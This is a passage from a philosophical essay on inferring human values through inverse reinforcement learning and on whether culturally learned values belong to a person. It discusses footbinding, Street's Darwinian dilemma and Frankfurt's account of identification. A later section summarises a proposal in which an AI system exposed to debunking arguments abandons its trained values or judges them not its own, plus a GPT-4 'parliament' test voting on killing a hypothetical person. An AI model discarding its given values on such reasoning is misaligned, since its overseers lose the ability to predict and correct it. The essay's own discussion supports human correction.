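Noisy rationality is one such assumption, and it rules out the reversed hunter. But it can mislead a machine when people make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman, Alice, who had nine days to finish a tedious task and did it on the last day. After six days, a model that assumed noisy rationality was very confident that she didn't care about the task. A model that also allowed for procrastination never became confident of this.

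Even with the right planner, behaviour may not show whether something is a means or an end. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that a noisily rational agent's rewards can include an added bonus for entering a situation, taken back on leaving with suitable discounting, without changing any of the agent's choices.

Suppose a reward tomorrow is worth 0.9 times as much as the same reward tonight. One hunter gets a reward of 5 from waking up in good standing with his neighbours, which is worth 4.5 to him the night before. Another gets 4.5 from giving itself and nothing from good standing. If giving always leads to good standing, and nothing else does, the two hunters make the same choices, even though the first gives only to gain good standing.

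The machine can tell them apart only if it sees them where giving has different consequences, such as in the dark. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a reward function learned in sufficiently varied environments can work in new ones, even when the data don't fully determine it.

Observing people in different groups can have a similar effect. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that each agent's total reward is

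own reward + λ × average reward of the others

where λ is the agent's altruism. It is 0 for a selfish agent, and 1 for an agent that cares as much about the others' average reward as about its own. They prove that when each agent appears in two groups, and the groups affect events differently enough, an observer can recover the agents' own rewards up to a constant. In simulations, their method also recovered levels of altruism accurately.

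This is harder with people who follow norms. The proof assumes that altruism stays the same whoever the agent is with. Hadza adults who moved camp contributed honey straws according to their new camp's norm. The model has no separate term for norms, so a machine using it could mistake a change of norm for a change in what the new neighbours want.

A machine could instead assume that members of a group share norms but have their own desires. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, found that people reason somewhat like this. They asked 200 Americans about a diner who might return a tray and a pedestrian who might drop litter. Participants thought a norm less likely to exist after someone broke it, but raised that estimate if an onlooker objected. They also expected norms to affect what people want, and what people do even when their wants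 stay the same.

Tan and Ong compared three models of this reasoning. In the first, norms affect actions only through desires. In the second, norms and desires affect actions separately. The third includes both effects, and it was the best at predicting judgements about littering but the worst at predicting those about the trays. The results therefore give a machine some guidance on how people interpret norms, but no settled rule for copying them.

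In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) simulated agents that assumed others probably follow shared norms. The agents' world had apple trees and a river that needed cleaning. When several agents acted against their own interests in the same way, a newcomer took this as evidence of a norm. Newcomers learned norms with far less experience than agents that learned only from sanctions. But Oldenburg and Tan themselves set how much each agent disliked breaking a norm. A newcomer could learn that a rule existed without learning whether anyone had internalized it.

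Current language models can also infer norms, though irrelevant regularities sometimes mislead them. *NormGym* (2026) retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had previously followed perfectly, this time giving the other agents a shared habit unrelated to the norm. The model did as well as before on most of the norms, but worse on two that forbade using a particular door. In one case, the other agents paused after every move, and the model inferred that they were queueing and giving way.

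### Learning to share onions

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to people from two cultural groups. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Earlier research had suggested that Latinos are more collectivistic, so the researchers expected them to share more.

Participants played a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook onion soup. Each round lasted 60 seconds, and each soup delivered earned ten points. The participant began in a kitchen where the onions were close to the stove. Another player, who had further to walk, called for help. The participant could leave an onion on a counter between the kitchens, but this took time away from cooking. Participants didn't know that the other player was a computer program.

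In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup on average, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups overlapped a good deal, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. In the second round, participants moved to the harder kitchen, where the program helped a randomly chosen half of them. Only participants who received help shared significantly more in the third round than in the first.

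The researchers trained their machines on only the first round. They extracted 2,958 sequences in which a participant picked up an onion and delivered it somewhere, and 476 of these ended in sharing. They then fitted a reward function to each group's sequences, based on features such as the player's position and who had an onion. Each function had to make a simulated player behave like the people in the data.

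Both groups' functions gave a high reward for onions in the player's own pot. On a scale where those onions were worth 1, the reward for the other player having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. The researchers also tested the functions in six new kitchens without further training. In all six, the Latino group's function gave sharing a higher reward relative to cooking than the White group's did.

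The transfer test replaced onions with money. A machine began with 5 units and another agent with 2. Over 100 steps, both had to pay random expenses, and the machine received larger payments than the other agent. At each step, the machine could keep its money or donate 1 unit. The researchers manually replaced "the other player has an onion" with "the other agent has the resource", and onions in the pot with the machine's own money. They kept the learned rewards of 0.27 and 0.08 and added a penalty for running out of money. Over 100 runs, the machine with the Latino group's rewards donated more often.

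The study gives better evidence that the machines learned each group's behaviour than that they learned its altruistic values. The University of Washington, where most of the researchers worked, announced that they had learned the values. A reward function is more than a list of recorded moves, since it can guide a machine in a new kitchen. But participants may have shared because they cared about the other player, followed a rule about helping or wanted to look generous. They received the same pay however many soups they delivered, so some may have cared less about their score. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only behaviour and did not ask about beliefs or intentions.

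The transfer test doesn't settle this, because no people played the donation game. The researchers supplied the link between onions and money, so the test shows what a machine does with the learned numbers, not whether Latino participants would donate more than White participants. Oliveira and colleagues say future studies should check this. They also cite research in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If people's sharing depends so much on the setting, a reward learned from how they share onions may be a poor guide to how they share money.

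It is also unclear how much of the difference came from culture. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and men shared more than women. Latino participants still shared significantly more after the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics, but the reward functions came from groups with different proportions of men and women.

Fitting one function to a whole group also treats the group as a single agent. A reward of 0.27 could mean that most members cared a little about the other player, or that a few cared a lot and the rest hardly at all. A machine meant to help one participant would need to distinguish these cases. Researchers could learn more by watching the same people in several games, including some where nobody could find out who had shared, and fitting a separate function to each person.

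### Inferring values from other values

People care about many things that a machine will never observe them choosing. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not having a scorpion in one's bedroom. Most people have never acted on this wish, but anyone who knows that they value their health can infer it. De Font-Reaulx argues that machines should likewise infer values from other values as well as from behaviour.

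His main example is a woman, Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then miss that she wants to avoid flu, and that she would have no use for the vaccine if she were already immune. De Font-Reaulx proposes to keep the two kinds of value separate:

value of an outcome = its intrinsic value + its expected effects on other things the person values

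Suppose the hunter values sharing at 5, before subtracting the value of the meat he gives up. One explanation is that he places no intrinsic value on sharing but wants to avoid his neighbours' anger, which he values at −10. If keeping everything has an even chance of making them angry and sharing removes that risk, sharing is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to him. Another explanation is that he doesn't mind their anger and gives sharing an intrinsic value of 5. The second explanation becomes more plausible if the machine has seen him quarrel with the same neighbours about everything else without seeming to mind, even if it has never seen him alone with meat.

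This method is more promising for inferring means than for inferring ends that people learned from their culture. A machine could work out that a hungry man wants a spear, but it could not work out from his hunger or his wish for company that he values giving exactly four portions as an end in itself. If conditioned reinforcement turned sharing into an end, the rewards that produced this change may no longer explain why he wants to share. The machine would have to learn the local norm from people who follow it, and then find out whether he had internalized it.

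The value learner could also ask him about his motives, although Hadza adults said yes to nearly every motive that interviewers suggested. *AI and My Values* (2026) tested whether a language model could infer people's values from casual conversations. Participants compared a chart of the values the model inferred with a chart based on their answers to a standard survey, without knowing which was which. Most of them (75%) thought the survey chart was more accurate. Some who preferred the model's chart had misunderstood survey questions, while those who preferred the survey chart often said the conversations had covered too little of their lives.

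## Whether a value's origin decides whose value it is

Suppose the machine eventually works out that the hunter values giving four portions for its own sake. Someone could still say that the value isn't really his, because his camp taught it to him and the camp has the custom only because it spread. This objection is an argument from origin:

1. Cultural selection favours norms that spread, rather than norms that are good for the people who follow them.
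2. A value that such a process installs in a person is not the person's own.
3. Therefore, the norms that people have internalized are not their own values.

The claim about cultural selection is roughly right, since customs that harm their followers can spread. Singh would add that people often keep a custom because it seems to serve their goals, so the customs that spread partly overlap with the customs that are good for people. One exception is the custom of young men giving choice cuts of meat to their elders. The claim that a value from such a process isn't the person's own is much more doubtful.

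### The parity reply

Natural selection doesn't aim at a person's good either. It gave people a taste for sugar, for example, which they keep even when it makes them ill. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich argues that people exist because bodies like theirs were a good way for genes to get copied. He thinks the popular idea that genes exist so that people can reproduce themselves is backwards.

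Individual learning doesn't always favour the learner's good either, because conditioned reinforcement attaches value to whatever regularly comes before a reward. If a value is a person's own only when the process behind it favours that person's good, then the hunter's hunger, his love for his children and his fondness for a particular song are no more his than the custom of sharing, and he has no values of his own.

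Someone could accept this conclusion, as Blackmore nearly does in *Review of The Robot's Rebellion*. She thinks there is no inner self that could rebel against genes and culture, and she sees no special reason to side with individual humans rather than with ecosystems or great literature. But if nobody has values of their own, internalized norms are no less a person's own than other values are. It would also be hard to say what was good for the hunter if nothing he wanted counted as his, unless his good did not depend on what he wanted.

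A process can plausibly ignore a person's good and still produce something that belongs to that person. Natural selection produced the human heart without regard to anyone's welfare, yet nobody thinks a person's heart is someone else's. Desires differ from hearts because people can reject them, as an addict may reject a craving. But an addict who does so is usually objecting to what the craving does to the rest of his life, not to how cravings evolved.

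### Memes and the robot's rebellion

A defender of the argument from origin might reply that culture is a worse source of values than genes. In *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, Richard Dawkins (1976) introduced the word "meme" for anything that passes from brain to brain by imitation, such as a tune or an idea. He argued that a cultural trait may have evolved "simply because it is advantageous to itself", without helping people or their genes. The threat of hell fire, for example, greatly distresses people, but it also frightens them into religious observance, and they teach their children both the religion and the threat. Dawkins stressed that memes have no purposes and that calling them selfish is a figure of speech.

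Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on The Robot's Rebellion* (2018) argues that we should expect memes to be more destructive than genes because a meme can spread without its carrier surviving. Suppose a young man would convert two people to his faith over a long life. If he instead dies for it at 20, before converting anyone, and the story of his death converts three people, his death has helped the faith spread. Had he lived, he would also have had two children, each with an even chance of inheriting any rare gene he carried. A rare gene that made him willing to die would therefore lose one copy on average, unless his death saved relatives who also carried it.

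This is a difference of degree, and it doesn't always count against culture. Learned rules about diet can protect people from their inherited appetites. Whether a desire harms someone is also separate from whether it is theirs, since a smoker's wish for a cigarette may be entirely his own.

Stanovich doesn't sort values by origin either. According to Blackmore, he distinguishes the interests of genes, memes and the person, whom he calls the "vehicle". He compares people to a Mars rover. Engineers can't steer it from Earth moment by moment, because signals take too long to arrive, so they give it general goals and enough intelligence to pursue them. Similarly, genes have given people general goals, which people can pursue even when doing so doesn't benefit their genes.

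Stanovich sometimes sides with reasoning against appetite, as when people try to eat less sugar. But he sides with instinct in the case of Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps his enslaved friend Jim escape and feels guilty about it. Stanovich favors Huck's instinctive sympathy over what his society taught him, because Huck had absorbed that teaching without reflecting on it. Stanovich also uses the term "contaminated mindware", which *A Taxonomy of Bias* describes as learned ideas or habits of thought that lead to maladaptive actions and resist critical evaluation. An idea can spread from person to person without fitting that description.

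In the Beautiful Minds interview *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, about 20 years after *The Robot's Rebellion*, Stanovich still recommends that people use hypothetical reasoning to criticize their own goals. They have no neutral standpoint, so they have to judge some goals by others. A commenter on *Stanovich, 'The Robot's Rebellion' (mini-review)* objects that people's own desires are themselves products of genes, memes, chance and manipulation by others. That would be a serious problem if a goal's origin decided whose it was, because the goals people used to criticize their other goals would not be theirs either. Stanovich's rebellion against genes and memes therefore makes sense only if people can make a goal their own whatever its source.

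The theory of memes is also a weak basis for claims about whose values people have. In a note to the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins wrote that he was not sure whether human culture allows a form of Darwinian evolution. He had mainly wanted to show that DNA might not be the only thing that could evolve by copying itself.

### When other people profit

Memes don't literally have interests, but people do. The elders who teach young men not to eat choice cuts get more meat if the young men internalize the taboo. Unlike genes or memes, the elders want the young men to have this value, so one could more reasonably say that it is really the elders' value. Nathan Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, argues that powerful coalitions deliberately shaped early moral norms and imposed them by force. If he is right, the elders' case may be fairly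 typical, though the coalitions he describes were majorities who wanted to promote the common good. Dawkins, by contrast, doubted that priests had been clever enough to plan the threat of hell fire.

Suppose two camps both have the taboo. In one, the elders invented it to get more meat. In the other, the elders sincerely believe that the cuts make young men ill, and they don't enjoy eating them. A young man in each camp has internalized the taboo, and both would respond the same way to any argument against it. It would be odd if only one of them owned his value, purely because of what their elders were thinking. Someone who believes that history matters could accept that difference, since a stolen watch doesn't belong to its wearer even if it looks just like one he bought.

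But whether others benefit can't be the test by itself. Parents who teach a child to be honest also benefit from the child's honesty, and everyone in the hunter's camp, including him, benefits from the custom of sharing. The elders seem to wrong the young men by deceiving them or discouraging them from thinking about the taboo, and people can do either without benefiting.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

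Some doubts about where a value came from are really doubts about whether it is correct. A raider who is wholeheartedly devoted to cruelty has a value that is his own but wrong. If a hypnotist made a slave owner believe that slavery is wrong, the belief would be correct even if we hesitated to call it his own.

In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true, but the person no longer has good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunkers similarly argue that moral beliefs are unjustified because natural selection shaped them without favouring true ones.

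The philosopher Sharon Street makes the best-known argument of this kind in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good, or that people have reason to do them, independently of anyone's evaluative attitudes, including those they would have after reflection.

Street begins by claiming that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. In most cultures, people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. Creatures that believed the opposite would have left fewer descendants. Selection shaped tendencies simpler than full moral judgements, such as feeling that a child's hunger calls for a response, and these tendencies then influenced people's judgements. She doesn't claim that people inherit the judgements themselves. Human morality would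 probably look very different if humans had evolved more like lions. Men might often feel they ought to kill other men's offspring.

Realists have to explain how this influence relates to the moral truths they believe in. If they say there is no relation, Street argues, people's values could match those truths only by luck, just as a boat bound for Bermuda would arrive only by luck if the wind and tides set its course. A realist could reply that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street answers that people reflect by testing some of their values against others, so if most of their values are wrong, reflection won't bring them closer to the truth.

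Realists can instead say that selection favoured ancestors who recognized moral truths, because recognizing them was useful. Street calls this the tracking account, and thinks there is a simpler explanation. People who judged that they should repay help tended to repay it, and this helped them leave descendants whether or not the judgement was true. An explanation of why it was useful to believe that a fire was nearby has to mention a real fire that could burn people, but an explanation of why it was useful to value one's children need not assume that children are valuable independently of what anyone thinks.

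Street concludes that realism is false, not that people should give up their values. On one alternative she describes, the hunter has a reason to share if he would still think so after testing that judgement against his other values and the facts. He can be mistaken about his reasons, because some of his present judgements might fail the test. Evolution has given him many of the values he starts with, but that doesn't count against them.

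Realists have several replies. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the main objections to the tracking account fail. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a particular claim about value is true and the other side if it is false. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes the common objection that Street's argument would also make reasons for belief depend on people's attitudes, a conclusion many philosophers find absurd. Street thinks her argument probably does extend to reasons for belief, so she would not regard this as a refutation.

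### When culture does the selecting

Street's argument is about inherited tendencies, but she says one could construct a similar dilemma for any cause that greatly influences people's values, provided there is a better explanation than tracking. The philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that cultural explanations would have the same effect. He argued that if a moral belief spread because communities that held it flourished, that doesn't by itself cast doubt on it. Cofnas replies that natural selection doesn't have to work through genes. If people hold a belief only because groups that held it outlasted other groups, its success is no better evidence of its truth than if it had spread genetically.

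The models of cultural evolution mostly support Cofnas. The equation for conformist learning applies equally to sharing meat and to burning it. Competition between groups could explain why Turkana norms forbid raiding other Turkana but encourage raiding everyone else, and that explanation doesn't depend on outsiders mattering less.

The hunter may owe his neighbours four portions, rather than some other number, because that is the local custom, just as drivers should keep to the left where everyone else does. Dale and Saad make a similar point about etiquette, which debunking arguments can't undermine because people's attitudes settle what counts as polite. Explaining how the custom arose casts no doubt on the claim that four is the right number here, but it may cast doubt on the claim that people ought to share at all, if that claim is supposed to be true whatever anyone thinks.

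People also change their culture deliberately, and they might choose norms because they recognize moral truths. Cofnas develops this possibility from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's theory of social selection. Boehm thinks that until about 250,000 years ago, dominant males ruled human groups much as they do chimpanzee groups. Then the other men banded together against them and enforced rules that required equality among men and made people share meat. Over many generations, punishment favoured people who internalized the group's rules. Boehm's date is speculative, but it fits a study of butchered bones from the Middle East. The cut marks on bones from 400,000 years ago run in many directions, while those from 200,000 years ago suggest that one person carved the meat and shared it out.

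If those early rule-makers had worked out some moral truths by reasoning, their punishments would have selected for people inclined to accept those truths. Cofnas calls this realist social selection and treats it as a serious scientific hypothesis, but argues that it probably didn't happen. Self-interest can explain most of the rules, because the men disliked being dominated and each knew he would sometimes come home without meat. Natural selection can explain these motives, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had led people to the rules that were independently right.

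This is a good reply to a realist who thinks that moral truth does not depend on what people want. It has less force against the view that rules are right because they protect people from hunger and domination, since the men could see from their own experience that their rules did this. Cofnas would object that natural selection also explains why people think hunger and domination are bad for them. But a follower of Street can accept that explanation and still hold that hunger and domination are bad, because on Street's view people's evaluative attitudes help to make them bad.

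A related dispute concerns moral progress. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that societies have converged on liberal values because people have gradually recognized that those values are correct. Cofnas replies that many people adopt liberal values out of self-interest, and that people in richer and safer societies find it easier to empathize with others. The convergence is therefore weak evidence that liberal values are true, though Cofnas adds that it is not evidence against moral realism either.

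### Debunking and the values of AI systems

Dale and Saad apply debunking arguments to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems act on an appropriate set of values. They think it matters how much a system can affect. It may be fine for a personal assistant to serve its user's preferences if it can significantly affect only that person, but a system that could shape humanity's whole future should not depend on one person's preferences. So if a machine only helps the hunter carry meat, the main thing is to identify which values are his, but if it makes rules for many camps, it also matters whether those values are right.

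If a debunking argument showed that all human values were hopelessly mistaken, engineers would have no idea which values to give a machine. Telling it to follow the true moral theory wouldn't solve the problem, because that decision would also rest on a value judgement. Dale and Saad find such sweeping arguments less plausible than narrower ones, such as the argument that people undervalue animals because humans evolved to favour their own group. They add that even an unsound argument can reasonably lower people's confidence in a moral view or persuade a machine to change its values.

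Building a machine that simply does what people want would not avoid the issue either, because people may want it to take account of the best evidence about where their values came from. If the machine combines many people's preferences, a debunking argument might affect whose preferences it should include, or what counts as a fair way to combine them.

Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't solve this problem. A machine might correctly infer the hunter's values, then abandon them after encountering a debunking argument. Engineers could try to train it on examples of people responding well to such arguments, but experts disagree about what a good response would be. Hiding the arguments from a capable system probably wouldn't work for long. Dale and Saad conclude that machines should err towards changing their values too little, because wrongly accepting a debunking argument could turn a safe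 machine into a catastrophic one, while wrongly ignoring one leaves a machine no more dangerous than it was before. They also conclude that people should be able to correct the machines.

Dale and Saad suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only with a high level of agreement. As a simple test, they imagine three copies of GPT-4, one utilitarian, one committed to strict moral duties and one to common-sense morality. The copies read invented evidence that evolution explains why humans think early death is bad. They then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. One vote against would stop them. Dale and Saad acknowledge that the parliament would work badly where inaction is dangerous, as in motorway driving.

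They also warn that a machine trained to take debunking arguments seriously might apply them to itself and decide that its initial values were not its own, since humans chose them, often for human purposes. The parity reply would apply too, because any values it adopted instead would also have come from somewhere.

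## Endorsement, history and other tests of whether a value is one's own

If every value comes from somewhere, the hunter's wish to share can be his own even though he learned it from his camp. But not every wish that motivates people is their own, and philosophers have proposed several tests of which ones are. This section applies each test to the same four imaginary people.

The hunter leaves four portions in the dark and is glad to be a man who does this. A herder grew up among people who think a man must strike anyone who insults him, and he wants to hit back even when nobody else has heard the insult. But his brother died in a feud, and he hates that he wants this. A mother in a Chinese town in the 1880s binds her daughter's feet because she thinks small feet are beautiful and proper. A fisherwoman never eats eel because of a taboo whose purpose nobody remembers, and she has never wondered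 what it was.

### Wanting to be moved by a desire

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed one test in a 1971 essay that Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. People have wishes about their own desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for a drug, to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it. Frankfurt is more interested in a person's wish for a particular desire to move them to act, which he calls a second-order volition.

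An addict who struggles against his craving has a second-order volition against it. Frankfurt thinks this volition makes the desire to abstain more truly his own, so the addict can sensibly say that the craving is a force other than his own. A second addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on, and Frankfurt calls him a "wanton". A third is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive it if it faded. He has made the craving his own, even if someone else deliberately addicted him.

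By this test the hunter owns his wish to share, and the mother owns her admiration for small feet if she wants it to guide her. The herder resembles the unwilling addict. The fisherwoman is a harder case because she has no opinion about her aversion to eel. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) makes the test easier for her to pass by arguing that it is enough to accept a desire, which most people do with most of their desires without noticing, some gladly and some with resignation. Her aversion is therefore her own unless part of her resists it. Frankfurt also rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to produce them. He thinks they become responsible by identifying with a desire now, however they came to have it.

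Ordinary judgements don't always follow this test. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes experiments in which people read about someone who rejects one of their own desires. Participants tended to say the desire was part of the person's true self if it was a desire to do something good, but not if it was a desire to do something bad. So the hunter's generosity may seem more his own than the herder's vengefulness partly because we approve of generosity.

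Watson's own essay in the collection objects instead that a second-order volition is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should represent what the person really wants. Someone could be as indifferent to his second-order volitions as the wanton is to his cravings, and adding a third order would only raise the same question again. Frankfurt had already replied that a decisive commitment to one desire "resounds" through all the higher orders. On Frankfurt's view, a man who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to work has no further question to settle. Watson thinks this stops the regress arbitrarily.

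According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later conceded that the idea of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure". He came to rely instead on a person's satisfaction with a motive, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explains as an absence of restlessness or resistance. This ends the regress, since a person can be satisfied without forming another desire. But thorough indoctrination could also remove restlessness and resistance. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) criticizes satisfaction as a description of a free person.

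Watson would ask what the person judges to be worth doing. He takes people's values to be the ends and principles that they would defend, in a cool and honest moment, as part of a good life. This test is stricter than asking whether they want something for its own sake. Watson describes people who can't bring themselves to divorce, although they see no justification for staying married. Their aversion rests only on their upbringing, and he considers it as non-rational as an appetite. The fisherwoman's aversion to eel is probably like this, so it isn't her own by Watson's test, although it is by Frankfurt's later one.

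Neither test deals well with indoctrination, because a regime that can train people to want something can also train them to think it worthwhile. Watson admits in his introduction that the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions its members from birth, might have all the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires. He adds that the problem applies equally to his own essay.

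### Learning how the desire arose

The natural remedy is to look at how a person acquired the desire. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes structural theories like Frankfurt's, which concern how a person's desires fit together, from procedural ones. Quante (2012) explains in *Autonomous by default* that John Christman's theory started from an account like Frankfurt's and added the person's history.

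In 1991, Christman set three conditions for a desire to be a person's own. The first, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, is that the person did not resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. The second is that nothing kept the person from reflecting, and the third is that the reflection was reasonably rational and free of self-deception.

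The hunter remembers smiles and praise, and he probably doesn't mind having learned to share that way. The herder remembers his uncles jeering at him until he fought a cousin, and he would have resisted this if he had understood it. The fisherwoman learned the eel taboo by copying the face her mother pulled at eels. Christman's test is about how she learned the taboo, so it doesn't matter that nobody knows how it began centuries earlier. The taboo's history matters only if knowing it would change her view of how she learned it.

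The mother is the hardest case. When she was seven, her aunts bound her feet and told her as she sobbed that she would be beautiful. She may now say they were right. But under the second condition, her approval counts only if she could have reached a different conclusion, and she may find it hard to think that the pain was for nothing when all the women in her family have bound feet.

The test also depends on guessing how someone would have felt in circumstances that never arose, and the answer could vary with her mood or with who told her the story. People can also dislike how they learned something without rejecting what they learned, like a pianist who loves to play but hated her teacher's methods. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman considers the further problem that tests of reflection seem to require more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. The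 test is also hard to apply to small children. A three-year-old has few settled views that would give her a reason to resist what her parents teach her, so it is unclear whose resistance we should imagine.

### Wanting only what one can get

Another worry about the mother is that she never had much choice. In Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster means an unconscious process that relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, as distinct from deliberately training oneself to want less. Elster used the fox to criticize utilitarianism. If people's preferences are the measure of a fair distribution, the fox loses nothing by going without grapes, even though he dislikes them only because he couldn't have them.

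This suggests a test of whether a person's preference came from a lack of options. The hunter passes, since he could eat all ten portions on any night when he is alone, and so does the fisherwoman, who could secretly cook an eel. The herder may have had no real option of ignoring insults if men who did so lost their cattle. The mother's case looks most like the fox's, because her own feet were bound by the time she was old enough to judge, and she had a strong motive to find them beautiful.

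The test is too broad, though. A man who, at 50, gives up hope of becoming a dancer and grows to love gardening has also adapted to what he can get, but his love of gardening may be entirely his own. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum therefore looks at what people lack as well as how their preferences formed. She argues that satisfying preferences deformed by poverty or oppression doesn't make people better off. Some critics reply that this view treats poor women as defective agents whose opinions others may disregard.

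Serene Khader tries to avoid this conclusion. On her account, a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in bad conditions, and it would probably change in better ones. People with such preferences may still reason well and know what they want. A woman may accept less food than her brothers because she needs the family's goodwill, and a mother may accept the binding of her daughter's feet so that the daughter can marry. Khader's account helps identify people whose circumstances need to change, but it leaves open whether a preference is their own.

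### Valuing a practice and being trapped in it

A mother who binds her daughter's feet only to get her married doesn't value binding for its own sake, so the question of whether that value is her own doesn't arise. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) argues that many families bound their daughters' feet for this reason. Binding usually began when a girl was six to eight. It bent her four smaller toes under and forced the sole towards the heel, leaving a foot about four inches long. Perhaps one girl in ten died. The practice lasted about a thousand years, and even families who opposed it continued to bind their daughters' feet.

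Mackie's explanation is that parents wanted their daughters to marry, and thought that men would refuse a woman with natural feet. Everyone would have been better off if all families had stopped together, but a family that stopped alone might leave its daughter unmarried. To illustrate with invented numbers, let x be the proportion of other families who leave their daughters' feet natural:

value of binding = 2x

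value of not binding = 10x − 3

If everyone else binds, a family gets 0 by binding and −3 by not binding. If nobody else does, it gets 2 by binding and 7 by not binding. Each custom is therefore stable once it is common. Binding remains the better choice until x, the share of other families that don't bind, reaches 0.375, where the two payoffs are equal.

Reformers formed associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In the example, once 30% of families have joined, members get 10 × 0.3 − 3 = 0, so they are no worse off than when everyone bound. A member could still do slightly better by secretly binding, but breaking a public pledge would damage the family's honour. If the members then persuade people that binding is more harmful than they had thought, and this lowers the value of binding by 1, the tipping point falls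 to 25%. With 30% of families, the association is already past that point, so other families now do better by stopping too.

Something like this seems to have happened with footbinding in China. A ban in 1665 failed despite severe penalties. Missionaries founded the first association against the practice for their converts in 1874, and a Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area, the proportion bound was 99% in 1889, 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. If most mothers had wanted footbinding for its own sake, we would expect it to have lasted longer.

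The anthropologist Hill Gates doubts that the associations did much to end footbinding outside the cities. Almost none of the people she surveyed recalled any direct campaigning. She thinks binding declined because factories undercut the textiles that girls with bound feet made at home. Mackie replies that the explanations are compatible, and in both, binding was largely a means to something else. Some women may still have valued it for its own sake. That attachment could also disappear quickly if it depended on a false belief, such as the common belief that binding was good for health. Mackie calls a belief a trap when testing it seems too risky, and no mother would endanger her daughter's marriage to find out whether binding was healthy.

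Mackie also discusses a 1980 survey of Somali university students about female genital cutting, which gives more direct evidence of a trap. Of the 70 women, 60% thought the practice should end, but 66% planned to have it done to their daughters, so at least 26% planned it despite thinking it should end. Mackie later told UC San Diego's *It Takes a Village or 10* that parents do it because they love their daughters, and will stop for the same reason. By 1998, villages in Senegal had reinvented the pledge without having heard of Mackie's theory, as Mackie reports in a later essay.

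Unlike these students, the imaginary mother admires small feet. To find out how much she values binding for its own sake, one could ask how she would react if a rich family wanted a bride with natural feet. A trapped mother would gladly leave her daughter's feet alone, while one who valued binding would feel that her daughter was missing something, even if she agreed to the match.

### Other people's power

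A person whom others completely dominate could pass tests based only on that person's own mental states. Feminist philosophers have responded with relational accounts of autonomy, several of which Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). Stoljar argues there that women who have internalized oppressive norms can lack autonomy even if they meet the usual conditions for reflection.

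In *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, Baumann (2008) distinguishes two versions of the idea. On causal accounts, people need certain relationships in order to develop and exercise autonomy. A girl, for example, learns to form her own opinions partly because someone asks for them. On constitutive accounts, a person's social position is part of what autonomy is, so someone who thinks clearly may still lack autonomy because of her position.

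The causal version is easy to accept and fits Heyes's evidence that conversation helps children's moral reasoning develop. The constitutive version is harder to accept, because women who opposed foot-binding often lived under the same restrictions as women who defended it. If their social position made the defenders' values not their own, the same would seem to be true of the opponents' values. A proponent of the account could reasonably answer that a woman may own her opposition to binding while lacking the power to live by it. But if social position only affects how freely she can act on her values, something else must determine whether they are her own.

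### Norms that make up the self

All of these tests seem to depend on the idea that a person receives norms from outside and then accepts or rejects them. The sociologist Talcott Parsons thought this idea was misleading, because children's personalities form partly through the norms they internalize. If so, the camp did not impose its custom on a hunter who already had his own views about meat.

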